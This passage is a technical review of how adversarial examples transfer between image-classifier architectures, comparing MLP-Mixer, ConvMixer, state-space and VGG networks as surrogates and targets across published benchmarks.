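Hwang and colleagues grouped 69 classifiers into ten clusters using only transfer scores. Several networks did not cluster with their nominal architecture family.

| Network | How it combines positions | Stem | Clusters with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP-S24 | Fixed weights | 16 by 16 patches | DeiT, ViT-S |
| gMLP-S | Fixed weights with gating | 16 by 16 patches | DeiT, ViT-S |
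| ResMLP-B24 | Fixed weights | 8 by 8 patches | Swin-T |
| ConvNeXt-T | Depthwise convolution | 4 by 4 patches | Swin-T |
| ConvMixer | Depthwise convolution | 7 by 7 patches | PoolFormer, ResNeSt-50 (a ResNet variant) |
| PoolFormer-M48 | Average pooling | 7 by 7 convolution that moves 4 pixels at a time | ConvMixer, ResNeSt-50 |
| ViT-B/32 | Attention | 32 by 32 patches | CNNs such as RegNetX and HRNet |

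Two of the clusters match the networks' stems almost exactly. One consists of all seven networks that cut the image into separate 16 by 16 patches. It includes ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S as well as DeiT and ViT-S, so a network can share a cluster with ordinary transformers without having attention. ResMLP-S24 doesn't use layer normalization either. The other cluster consists of all seven networks with a 4 by 4 patch stem, plus ResMLP-B24. The two ResMLP models have the same kind of layers and the same depth, but ResMLP-B24, which has smaller patches, groups with Swin-T, while ResMLP-S24 groups with DeiT. ResMLP-B24 is also a larger network, which may contribute to the difference.

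A third cluster, by contrast, contains seven models that all have different stems, including PiT-S, PiT-B and Visformer-S. All seven use some form of attention, so attention, or something that usually accompanies it, may matter when stems differ.

Networks with patch stems do not always group with transformers. ConvMixer has a patch stem but groups with PoolFormer and several CNNs. ViT-B/32 has both a patch stem and attention, but its cluster is mostly CNNs. That cluster also includes a small ViT that takes its tokens from a ResNet front end, one token per 32×32 pixels. ViT-B/32's grouping with CNNs agrees with tests by Mahmood and colleagues on small images, in which it was a better surrogate for CNNs than ViT-B/16.

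Patch size is hard to separate from hierarchy, in which the grid of positions shrinks from stage to stage. The networks with 4 by 4 stems are hierarchical, while nearly all of those with 16 by 16 stems keep one grid. ResMLP-B24 keeps one grid but still groups with the hierarchical networks, which favours patch size as the explanation. However, Hwang and colleagues list it as hierarchical, along with gMLP-S and ConvMixer, which also keep one grid. Their regression's estimate of how much hierarchy matters is therefore unreliable.

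The clusters don't show that the stem causes the grouping. Networks with the same stem often come from the same few years and have similar training recipes, and training alone changed transfer substantially in the same study. The method also assigns every network to one of ten groups, so ConvMixer and ViT-B/32 may be in their groups only because they fit the others even less well. Retraining one network with several stems under a single recipe would test the stem's effect directly.

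### MLP-Mixer as a surrogate

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three Mixer models: the base-size Mixer-B/16, the larger Mixer-L/16, and Mixer-Glu. Mixer-Glu replaces the plain MLPs with gated ones, in which one part of the output scales another. The attacks used 50 steps, a perturbation budget of 16, and 1,000 ImageNet images that every network in the study classified correctly.

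Each table cell gives the percentage transfer rate of a plain momentum attack, followed by the rate after adding the masking described below. SwinMLP-B is Swin with its attention replaced by MLPs.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | ResMLP-36 | SwinMLP-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 21.3 → 41.6 | 9.6 → 22.6 | 8.7 → 22.0 | 12.3 → 38.7 | 21.5 → 52.2 | 9.1 → 20.7 |
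| Mixer-L/16 | 16.9 → 26.5 | 7.0 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 5.9 | 8.5 → 13.6 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Mixer-Glu | 32.6 → 33.1 | 15.3 → 19.3 | 15.5 → 22.9 | 23.8 → 39.0 | 46.9 → 71.6 | 12.9 → 20.0 |

The plain attack gives little sign of a vulnerability specific to MLP models. Examples from Mixer-B/16 fool VGG-16 about as often as ResMLP-36, and SwinMLP-B about as often as they fool ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. With Mixer-Glu as the surrogate, DeiT-B is nearly twice as easy to fool as SwinMLP-B. DeiT-B is a transformer with the same 16-pixel patches as Mixer, while SwinMLP-B is an MLP model that works within small windows. This fits the clusters, which patch layout predicted better than the presence of attention did.

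The differences between the three Mixers are larger than most of the differences between target families. Against ResMLP-36, the plain attack succeeds 8.5% of the time when generated on Mixer-L/16 and 46.9% when generated on Mixer-Glu. Against DeiT-B, the rates are 2.8% and 23.8%. Whether MLP models appear to be weak or fairly good surrogates can therefore depend on which Mixer is tested.

### Masking each Mixer layer

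Lyu and colleagues suspected that the attack overfits to the exact way the surrogate, Mixer, combines tokens and channels. To counter this, they perturb the network while the attack runs.

1. The image enters the surrogate. Before each Mixer layer $i$, the input is a table $I_i$ with one row per patch and one column per channel.
2. With probability $P = 0.7$, the attacker draws a mask $M_i$ of the same size, in which each entry is 1 with probability $p = 0.8$ and 0 otherwise. In the remaining cases the mask is all ones.
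3. The layer receives $I_i \odot M_i$ instead of $I_i$ and does its token mixing and channel mixing as usual.
4. The attacker backpropagates the loss through the masked network and uses the gradient in an ordinary momentum step.

On average the masks remove 14% of the entries ($0.7 \times 0.2$). They affect the backward pass as well, since

$$\nabla_{I_i} J = M_i \odot \nabla_{(I_i \odot M_i)} J.$$

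The skip connection also carries the masked table, so a removed entry receives no gradient from that layer. Each random mask in effect gives the attacker a slightly different Mixer to attack.

Masking roughly doubles the momentum attack's transfer from Mixer-B/16 to every target in the table except DeiT-B, where it triples. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to breaking Mixer's two mixing steps. A more general explanation is at least as likely, since the gain is similar on CNNs, transformers and MLP models. Masking resembles dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, which other researchers have used to vary CNN surrogates.

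The largest reported gain from masking is 38.0 points, for DIM attacks transferred from Mixer-L/16 to ResMLP-36. Masking raises their fooling rate from 6.9% to 44.9%, still slightly below the 46.9% that a plain momentum attack reaches from Mixer-Glu. Masking adds much less when the baseline is strong. DIM from Mixer-Glu fools ResMLP-36 73.0% of the time without masking and 79.5% with it.

Lyu and colleagues also combined masking with two methods, designed for ViTs, that compute predictions from intermediate layers as well as the last one. With all of these additions, Mixer-B/16 was a better surrogate than DenseNet-201 against VGG-16, MobileNet-V2 and an adversarially trained EfficientNet. DenseNet-201 appears to have received no similar improvements, so the comparison shows how far a Mixer surrogate can be improved but is little evidence of which architecture is the better source.

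Adversarial examples made on a ViT transfer well to MLP models. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports results for MuMoDIG, an attack that averages gradients along several paths towards the image. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, MuMoDIG fools ResMLP 96.7% of the time and MLP-Mixer 89.1%, compared with 71.3% to 80.4% for Inception-v3, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. This could be because the MLP models are similar to the ViT, but they could also be easier to fool in general, since the attack also fools the small CNN MobileNet 86.0% of the time.

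### ConvMixer and the patch stem

ConvMixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, then processes them only with depthwise and 1 by 1 convolutions. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test whether the patch stem causes the low transfer between CNNs and ViTs. The study enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and attacked them with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, using a budget of 8/255.

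| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 17.2 |
| ConvMixer | 48.9 | 47.6 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

If the patch stem were the cause, examples from ResNet-18 should rarely fool ConvMixer, and they do fool it less often than they fool the ViT. ConvMixer should also be a much better surrogate for the ViT than ResNet-18, but it is only about 4 points better, and its examples fool the three CNNs more often than they fool the ViT. With a targeted version of the attack, the ViT's error rate is 10.6% on examples from ConvMixer and 5.5% on examples from ResNet-18, a larger ratio but a similar gap in points. A patch stem may make a network harder to fool with examples from a CNN without giving it the same weaknesses as other networks that use patches.

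Iijima and colleagues conclude that ConvMixer's examples could not mislead the other networks, but those examples fooled them 36% to 49% of the time. The clearest pattern is that ConvMixer fools ResNet-18 almost three times as often as the reverse. Other differences weaken any conclusion about the stem, since the ViT had been pre-trained and a CIFAR image enlarged sevenfold contains little real detail at the scale of single pixels. Transfer also depends on the attack, and examples from FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, fool other networks at most 1.35% of the time.

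Iijima and colleagues trained ConvMixers on images scrambled block by block with a secret key, a proposed defence against adversarial attacks. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ConvMixer fooled the versions trained on shuffled pixels or flipped bits 71% to 75% of the time, more often than they fooled any other architecture. They fooled versions trained on images scrambled with a stronger cipher only about 31% of the time, less often than they fooled ResNet-18. In this experiment, sharing an architecture helped transfer only when the networks' inputs were similar enough.

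### Visformer and PiT in recent benchmarks

Visformer begins with a 7 by 7 convolution and uses batch normalization, as ResNet does, before its attention layers. PiT starts from overlapping patches and relies on attention, but shrinks its grid as a CNN does. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, simple attacks from ResNet-50 fooled both models less often than they fooled the CNNs. The results are clearer with stronger attacks. SIA and BSR transform blocks of the image before each gradient computation, while TGR and ATT even out the gradients inside a ViT surrogate. The table gives transfer rates in percent.

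| Surrogate, attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Visformer | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SIA | surrogate | 83.1 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-50, BSR | surrogate | 90.8 | 89.3 | 84.7 | 79.9 | 54.3 |
| ViT, TGR | 57.9 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 61.3 | surrogate |
| ViT, ATT | 61.1 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 68.3 | surrogate |

Visformer behaves like a hybrid. Adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fool it about as often as they fool Inception-v3, a pure CNN, and examples from ViT fool it more often than they fool either CNN in the table. LTP, which trains a separate network to produce perturbations, fools Visformer 98.4% of the time, matching its rates on the CNNs, but fools PiT 69.7% of the time and ViT 53.5%.

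PiT doesn't fit a simple ranking by similarity. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it is closer to ViT than Visformer is, but TGR examples from ViT fool it no more often than they fool Inception-v3. PiT may be a fairly resistant target. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) also found that PiT-B and ViT-B were the targets that separated strong attacks from weak ones. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, its method beat all but one rival on these two networks by at least 17.4 points.

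Training can bring a surrogate closer to a second family without changing its architecture. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) aligns a surrogate with a second network (the witness). When ViT-B was aligned with ResNet-50, the PatchOut attack gained 42.0% on DenseNet-121 and 42.6% on Swin-B. It also gained 45.0% on ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 was the witness and therefore not an unseen target. The gain on Swin-B is surprising because Swin-B is a transformer like the surrogate, and it suggests that what a ViT learns from a ResNet also helps against hierarchical transformers.

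### ConvNeXt as surrogate and target

In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, adversarial examples made with an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255 fooled ConvNeXt-B about as rarely as they fooled Swin-B. Both rates were so low that they are stronger evidence that the two models resist these attacks than that they resemble each other.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, used ResNet-50, ViT-B, two adversarially trained networks and ConvNeXt-T as surrogates, including ConvNeXt-T because it borrows from transformer design. The baseline attacks averaged the outputs of all five. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, I-FGSM fooled the larger ConvNeXt-L 36.3% of the time, slightly below the 40.4% average for ordinary CNN targets. It fooled Swin-S 8.8% of the time, less often than ViT-S (10.0%) or DeiT-S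 (14.1%).

These results are surprising if ConvNeXt and Swin share most of their weaknesses, since ConvNeXt-T was one of the surrogates. Under SIA the rates rise to 91.4% for ConvNeXt-L and 42.9% for Swin-S, still a wide gap. The ensemble may have diluted ConvNeXt's contribution, which the experiment can't isolate. However, the clusters show only that ConvNeXt and Swin are closer to each other than to most other networks, so they can still differ greatly.

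PoolFormer gives a more consistent result. Zheng and colleagues group it with the transformers because its blocks have the same layout, although it averages neighbouring positions instead of using attention. I-FGSM fools PoolFormer-S 29.0% of the time, at least twice as often as it fools ViT-S, DeiT-S, TNT-S, Swin-S or XCiT-S. SIA fools it 86.2% of the time, above its average for ordinary CNNs. A PoolFormer also clusters with CNNs, so in this case replacing attention with a local operation seems to affect transfer more than the block layout does.

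### State-space models

State-space models are a newer alternative to attention. They read the patches as a sequence and keep a running summary, the state $s_t$, which each new patch $p_t$ updates:

$$s_t = A\,s_{t-1} + B\,p_t.$$

A third matrix, $C$, turns the state into the output for that patch.

Mamba computes some of these matrices from the input, so the mixing depends on the image, as it does in attention. VMamba applies Mamba to images by scanning the patches horizontally and vertically, and it shrinks its grid in stages, as Swin does.

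*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) used PGD to measure transfer between VMamba and three transformers. Its white-box attacks used a perturbation budget of only 1/255. The table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial images for the small version of each model.

| Transformer | Fall in its accuracy under VMamba's examples | Fall in VMamba's accuracy under its examples |
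|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| DeiT-S | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Swin-S | 13.5 | 7.4 |

Target fragility can't explain why Swin stands out. Under white-box PGD, Swin-S keeps 18.3% accuracy, DeiT-S 16.4% and ViT-S 9.3%, so Swin-S is the most robust of the three. In the last column the target is always VMamba, so target fragility is constant. The remaining explanations are similarity and Swin being a stronger source in general. Du and colleagues favour similarity and credit the shared hierarchical structure.

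The tiny models show the same pattern, but the base models are less consistent. Adversarial examples from one base-size VMamba lower Swin-B's accuracy by 14.7 points, while those from another lower it by only 3.5, a difference that the models' designs don't obviously explain. The comparison also can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of the small patches that usually go with it. Vim, which puts Mamba blocks into a ViT-like layout, could help separate the effect of layout from that of the mixing operation. If layout matters most, adversarial examples should transfer between Vim and ViT more readily than between VMamba and ViT.

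Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* that visual state space models keep over 90% robustness against even strong coarse perturbations but fail quickly under fine ones. Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness to fine detail in MLP-Mixer and the ResNet, but not in the plain ViTs. Image-dependent mixing over long distances, which VMamba has, is therefore not enough to give a model a ViT's resistance to fine perturbations.

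## VGG networks as surrogates

VGG networks have the simplest design of the common ImageNet classifiers, a stack of 3 by 3 convolutions with no attention, parallel branches or skip connections. They have the strongest reputation as surrogates, largely because of the 2018 comparison by Su and colleagues. Later experiments support that reputation for some attacks and contradict it for others, and it is still unclear why adversarial examples made on VGG networks sometimes transfer so well.

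### The 306-pair study

Su and colleagues compared 18 networks from seven families: AlexNet, two VGG networks, five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets (small CNNs meant for phones) and NASNet, which was found by automated search. They tested each network's adversarial examples on the other 17, giving 306 ordered pairs. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet, with VGG-16 at 71.5% and VGG-19 at 71.1%.

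For each surrogate, the researchers started from 1,000 random ImageNet images and dropped those it misclassified. They then ran FGSM, I-FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD-L1, a relative of Carlini–Wagner that also penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In the targeted tests, a transfer counted if the chosen label was among the target model's five most likely labels. Most later studies require it to be the most likely label.

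Adversarial examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred significantly better than those from the other networks in both targeted and untargeted tests, and the VGG rows stood out as stripes in the transfer matrices. Su and colleagues say this held for all attack methods, but also that the most transferable family may vary with the attack. Examples transferred very well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but poorly in the other direction.

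The perturbation budgets were far larger than is now usual. Su and colleagues ran I-FGSM at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which corresponds to 25.5, 51 and 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. All three are well above the common budget of 16, and the largest, almost five times that, is plainly visible. Fooling the surrogate itself takes a much smaller change. Based on a line that Su and colleagues fitted to their measurements, the smallest change that makes VGG-16 predict a randomly chosen label is about 6.5. VGG examples transferred well at all three budgets, so the result doesn't depend on the most extreme one.

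Differences in image size may have added some errors. When an example came from a network with smaller inputs than the target, the researchers surrounded it with a white border instead of enlarging it, because resizing weakened the attacks. The border itself could confuse a target such as Inception-v3, which would make VGG look like a better surrogate than it is. But DenseNets and the largest MobileNet take images of the same size as VGG, and their examples did not transfer as well, so the border can't fully explain VGG's advantage.

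### Identifying a hidden architecture

With I-FGSM at a budget of 0.3, transfer between different depths of the same architecture was close to 100% for ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks, but transfer between architectures was often much lower. Su and colleagues suggested that an attacker could use this pattern to identify a hidden classifier's architecture, by crafting adversarial examples on a known model of each architecture and seeing which set fooled the classifier most often.

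Adversarial examples generated on VGG networks would make poor probes because they fool many kinds of network. Examples from the strongest recent attacks would also make poor probes, since they now fool nearly every ordinary network. The method needs an attack that overfits its surrogate, such as I-FGSM with many steps.

Differences in training can also mislead an attacker who tries to infer a network's architecture from which adversarial examples fool it. In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled networks of other architectures more often than they fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. An attacker who used these examples as probes would have ruled out the correct architecture.

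### VGG-16 at a budget of 16

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, compared VGG-16 with ResNet-152 as surrogates at the usual budget. The table gives error rates under untargeted attack for two target models, an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 and an adversarially trained version. The ordinary model classified every clean image correctly, so all of its errors in the table come from transferred attacks. The adversarially trained version misclassified 2.2% of the clean images.

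| Attack | Ordinary target, from ResNet-152 | Ordinary target, from VGG-16 | Robust target, from ResNet-152 | Robust target, from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.0 | 55.5 | 12.1 | 29.2 |
| I-FGSM | 6.9 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 52.3 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 38.0 |
| DIM | 80.0 | 78.5 | 28.5 | 46.3 |

VGG-16 is a better surrogate than ResNet-152 in every comparison but one, which supports the 2018 finding at a realistic budget. The exception is with DIM, where random resizing and padding raise ResNet-152 to the level of VGG-16 on the ordinary target, but not on the robust one. The resizing probably removes some of the model-specific part of ResNet-152's gradient, and this part may be smaller in VGG-16.

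The asymmetry also favours VGG as a source. Under MI-FGSM, ResNet-152 misclassified 74.8% of the adversarial examples generated on VGG-16, and VGG-19 misclassified 57.9% of those generated on ResNet-152. The gap is wider among images that each target classified correctly without the attack, at about 74% against 51%, because VGG-19 misclassified 14.5% of the clean images and ResNet-152 only 3.9%.

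The exact depth of the VGG network seems to matter less. Against commercial image-recognition services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found VGG-16 a slightly better surrogate than VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-19.

### Rival explanations

At least five properties of VGG networks could account for their strength as surrogates, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
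| Later CNNs build on the same plain convolutions | AlexNet, another plain stack, should also transfer well, and CNNs should be easier targets than transformers |
| Early VGG layers discard fragile features | Making another network's features more robust should improve it as a surrogate, and VGG should resist examples from ResNets |
| VGG has no skip connections | Other networks without them should transfer well |
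| VGG is less accurate | Other networks of the same accuracy should transfer equally well |
| VGG's activations are large because nothing normalizes them | Adding batch normalization should make VGG a weaker surrogate |

Su and colleagues' own results are evidence against accuracy as the explanation for VGG's strength as a surrogate. Inception-v1 (69.8%) and the largest MobileNet (70.9%) were almost exactly as accurate as the VGG networks, but adversarial examples made on them transferred less well. AlexNet was much less accurate (56.9%), and its examples also transferred less well.

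Su and colleagues favoured the explanation based on plain convolutions, but only as a guess. AlexNet is again a problem for this explanation, because its layout of convolutions is simple like VGG's. Naseer and colleagues also found that attacks on VGG's internal features transferred better than attacks on AlexNet's or SqueezeNet's. The explanation could still hold if small filters are the shared element that matters, since AlexNet's first two layers use 11 by 11 and 5 by 5 filters. Testing that would require retraining AlexNet or VGG with different filters.

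Lacking skip connections is not enough to make a network a good surrogate either. Inception-v2 has none, and its adversarial examples transferred poorly to VGG-16. The main evidence for the skip-connection explanation comes from neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture by matching the internal features of a trained classifier. It works well with VGG networks and badly with ResNets. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) traces the difference to skip connections, which concentrate the activation in a few places and so give the network's feature maps low entropy. The experiments concern the quality of repainted pictures, so they don't show that the same property affects adversarial transfer.

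The idea that VGG discards fragile features has the most evidence, some of it from style transfer. Fragile features are patterns that help a network predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, built on an experiment in which several architectures learned from the fragile features of a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from those features were also more vulnerable to transferred adversarial examples, and VGG learned the least. Nakano then replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and style transfer improved drastically.

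In a reply published with the article, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues measured how easily an attack can disturb a single layer $f$:

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \lVert f(x') - f(x_1)\rVert_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert_2\big]}.$$

The ratio is the furthest that a small change to an image can move the layer's output, divided by the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. A low ratio means the layer is robust. The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. This would explain why VGG behaves like a robust network in some respects even though its final predictions are about as easy to attack as a ResNet's.

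Naseer and colleagues connected the idea to adversarial transfer with SSP, an attack that doesn't use labels. It adds random noise to an image, then repeatedly changes the pixels to push the features at one layer as far as possible from those of the original. Used on the third layer of VGG-16's third block, it fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 85.9% of the time, more than any attack in the table above. Attacks on earlier and later layers transferred less well, perhaps because earlier layers detect only simple patterns and later ones are too closely tied to the labels.

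They also ran the attack on two versions of ResNet-50, one of them adversarially trained. The adversarially trained version was the better surrogate, as the explanation predicts, and the difference must come from training because the architecture was the same. But that version was also trained on a subset of ImageNet, so adversarial training was not the only difference. The experiment also shows only that robust features can lead to high transfer, not whether they explain VGG's.

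Aldahdooh and colleagues' compression test offers some support, since VGG-16's own adversarial examples survived the loss of fine detail much better than ResNet-50's did.

Two results fit the fragile-feature account poorly. If VGG can't use ResNet-50's fragile features, examples from ResNet-50 should seldom fool it, but in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than any other undefended target. In the 2021 paper on style transfer, VGG beats ResNet at the task even when both have random weights. An untrained network can't have learned robust features, although the way its layers are built could still make them sturdy in the sense of $R(f)$.

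Large activations are the easiest of the five to test in isolation, since VGG networks are widely available with and without batch normalization. Wu and colleagues' VGG surrogates had batch normalization and were weak, while Su and colleagues' did not have it and were strong. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the two studies also used different attacks and budgets.

*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) reports mixed results for VGG networks with batch normalization as surrogates, using attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change to the image. A single VGG-16 fooled a 110-layer ResNet 27.2% of the time, while the ResNet fooled VGG-16 12.7% of the time. But when the target was a wide ResNet, the 110-layer ResNet succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for VGG-16 and 14.4% for VGG-19.

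### Transformers as targets

Su and colleagues tested only CNNs, so their study couldn't show how VGG examples transfer to transformers. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, ran eight attacks on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 with a nominal budget of 16. The table gives transfer rates in percent for five of them. GI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM, while BFA, ILPD and P2FA disturb the surrogate's intermediate features. LTA is the paper's own method.

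| Attack | ViT-B/16, from VGG-16 | ViT-B/16, from ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, from ResNet-152 | Swin-T, from VGG-16 | Swin-T, from ResNet-50 | Swin-T, from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 16.7 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 49.1 | 36.2 | 49.6 |
| ILPD | 32.9 | 46.1 | 55.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| BFA | 30.4 | 49.5 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| P2FA | 15.2 | 39.4 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| LTA | 93.7 | 71.3 | 81.7 | 98.8 | 91.4 | 95.6 |

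Whether VGG-16 is a good surrogate for transformers depends almost entirely on the attack. Across eight attacks and four transformer targets, it beats ResNet-50 in 15 of 32 comparisons, no better than chance. When the target is Inception-v3, it beats ResNet-50 under seven of the eight attacks. This partly fits the idea that VGG shares more basic features with other CNNs than with transformers.

LTA's average of 98.4% over nine networks, including VGG-16 itself, is the strongest recent evidence in VGG's favour. LTA changes a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. An autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion makes the code and turns the changed code back into an image. This tends to produce smooth, coarse perturbations. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG does so well here because its features are simpler and more generic.

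Another possibility is that LTA exceeds its budget. It only penalizes changes above 16, at ten times the average excess with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 32 instead of 16 would cost

$$10 \times \frac{16}{255} \approx 0.63$$

in units of the classification loss. The attack gains more than that whenever the extra change roughly halves the probability of the correct label. Larger changes transfer better, and if the loss rises further on VGG-16 than on the ResNets, VGG-16's examples may also be the most heavily altered. Comparing the surrogates after clipping every image to 16 would settle this.

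*Latent Danger Zone* ranks VGG-16 lower. With MuMoDIG, examples from VGG-16 fooled DeiT-B 56.0% of the time, ViT-S 61.5% and Swin-T 74.3%. The rates for ResNet-50 were 73.4%, 77.7% and 82.2%, and those for DenseNet-121 were within about three points of ResNet-50's. VGG-16 also came last with L2T, on all three transformers and on Inception-v3. The paper's SIA results can't be used for this comparison because the figures for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are identical on five of the six targets, almost certainly because of a copying error.

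MuMoDIG and L2T, like DIM, use many altered versions of the image. Such methods seem to help ResNets and DenseNets more than VGG, which would explain why VGG stands out less now than when researchers relied on plain attacks. LTA is an exception, since it also resizes and crops the image at random.

Results are equally mixed for attacks that train a generator network to produce perturbations. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), CDA transferred much better when trained against ViT-B/16 than against VGG-19, while BIA transferred better when trained against VGG-19.

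### Targeted attacks

Su and colleagues also found VGG best for targeted attacks, but it does badly in recent tests. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a perturbation budget of 16 and 200 steps, and counted an attack as successful only if the target model's top label was the chosen one. Every attack used momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring. The VGG-16 had batch normalization. The table gives the average targeted transfer rate, in percent, across the other three CNNs and Swin.

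| Surrogate | Cross-entropy loss | Logit loss | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 | 38.6 | 60.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 | 24.2 | 51.6 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 17.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 12.7 |

With cross-entropy loss, VGG-16 is the worst surrogate of the four, averaging 0.2%. The averages slightly exaggerate its weakness, because VGG-16 is an easy target and so raises every surrogate's average except its own. On the three targets that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 share, the gap is still large, at 30.8% for ResNet-50 and 6.7% for VGG-16 with the logit loss.

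The loss function accounts for some of it. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the surrogate gives the chosen label and $l_t$ the corresponding logit, the score before softmax. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_t$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial l_t} = p_t - 1.$$

The derivative is $-0.5$ at $p_t = 0.5$ and $-0.001$ at $p_t = 0.999$, so the gradient almost vanishes once the surrogate is confident. In Zeng and colleagues' formulation, the attack adds each new gradient to the running sum without rescaling, so the large early gradients dominate and later steps barely change the direction. The logit loss, $-l_t$, avoids this problem because its derivative is $-1$ at every step.

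Switching to the logit loss multiplies VGG-16's rate by almost 40 but less than doubles ResNet-50's. This would make sense if VGG-16 became confident in the chosen label unusually early, though the paper doesn't track its confidence. VGG-16 remains far behind ResNet-50 under every loss, so vanishing gradients explain only part of the gap.

Zeng and colleagues attribute weak targeted transfer to differences in the image regions that networks use to recognize the target class. They mapped the regions that most influence each prediction and found that VGG-16's covered only 38% of ResNet-50's and 25% of Inception-v3's. Their method splits the image into 16 blocks and attacks nine random blocks along with the whole image, so that evidence for the target class appears in many places. Coverage of ResNet-50's regions rose to 65%, and VGG-16's average transfer under cross-entropy rose from 0.2% to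 10.2%. Because the measurements use only VGG-16 as the surrogate, they can't show that the mismatch is worse for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50.

Transformers are even harder to attack. With the logit loss, VGG-16's examples produced the chosen label 0.2% of the time on ViT-B/16, 1.4% on PiT, 6.5% on Swin and 6.7% on Visformer. ResNet-50's rates on the same models, in the same order, were 2.7%, 6.0%, 13.4% and 16.0%.

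These figures don't directly refute the 2018 result, because Su and colleagues allowed perturbations up to almost five times as large, counted an attack as successful if the chosen label was anywhere in the top five predictions, and used VGG networks without batch normalization. But at the usual perturbation limit and with current attacks, a VGG-16 with batch normalization is a poor surrogate for targeted attacks.

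### VGG networks as easy targets

Targeted attacks transfer much better to VGG-16 than from it. With the logit loss, VGG-16 gives the intended label to 61.9% of examples made on ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 does so for only 10.6% of examples made on VGG-16. Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that this is because a pattern associated with a label can push VGG-16 towards that label almost regardless of what else is in the picture. They ran a targeted attack on a plain grey image and added the perturbation, unchanged, to 1,000 photographs. When they made and tested the perturbation on VGG-16, 64.9% of the photographs received the chosen label. The same procedure reached 20.7% on ResNet-50 and 3.6% on Inception-v3.

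Untargeted results show the same fragility. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 54.6% of the time and ResNet-50 itself only 49.2%. VGG-16's figure includes images it misclassifies without any attack. If those made up 14.5% of the images, as they did for VGG-19 in Naseer and colleagues' test, the attack fooled about 47% of the rest. Apart from ResNet-50 itself, the only other undefended target with a higher uncorrected rate is MobileNet-v2, at 48.2%.

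This fragility can make VGG look similar to networks it has little in common with. Shaar and colleagues found that GI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 72.0% of the time and ResNet-152 65.0%, although ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. Under four of the other seven attacks, the success rates on the two targets are within one percentage point of each other. The fingerprinting method, which infers architecture from transfer alone, could therefore mistake a VGG network for a ResNet.

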